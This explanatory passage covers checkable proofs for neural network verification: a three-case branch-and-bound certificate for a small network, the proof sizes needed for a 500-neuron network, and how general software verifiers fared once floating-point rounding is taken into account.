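A verifier can also write down its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For a branch-and-bound search, the proof lists the cases and gives the multipliers that rule out a violation in each one. For the claim "y ≤ 2.5" in the small network, with the limits of −2 and 2, it needs three cases:

| Case | Constraints to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
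| a1 = 0 | h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2 | y ≤ 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 0 | y ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | h1 ≤ x1 + x2 and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 | y ≤ 2·x1 ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then uses the solver's multipliers to add up the constraints in exact arithmetic. It doesn't have to search, so its code can be short, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers. It must also check a proof of each neuron's limits, since a wrong limit would invalidate the rest.

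Larger searches need larger proofs. For the 500-neuron network trained on the first semidefinite bound, Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored an average of 4,641 nodes per image, which means about 2,300 final cases. With four constraints for each of the 298 unstable neurons, a proof for one image could need up to 2.8 million multipliers, not counting those for the pixel limits. Zhou and colleagues add that each existing proof-producing method works with only one verifier, so it cannot check the answers of most other tools.

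Even a checked proof assumes exact arithmetic, while the program that runs the network rounds its numbers. General software verifiers can analyse the program, including every rounding step, but they settle few problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist, and PeSCo wrongly reported that 10 properties held.
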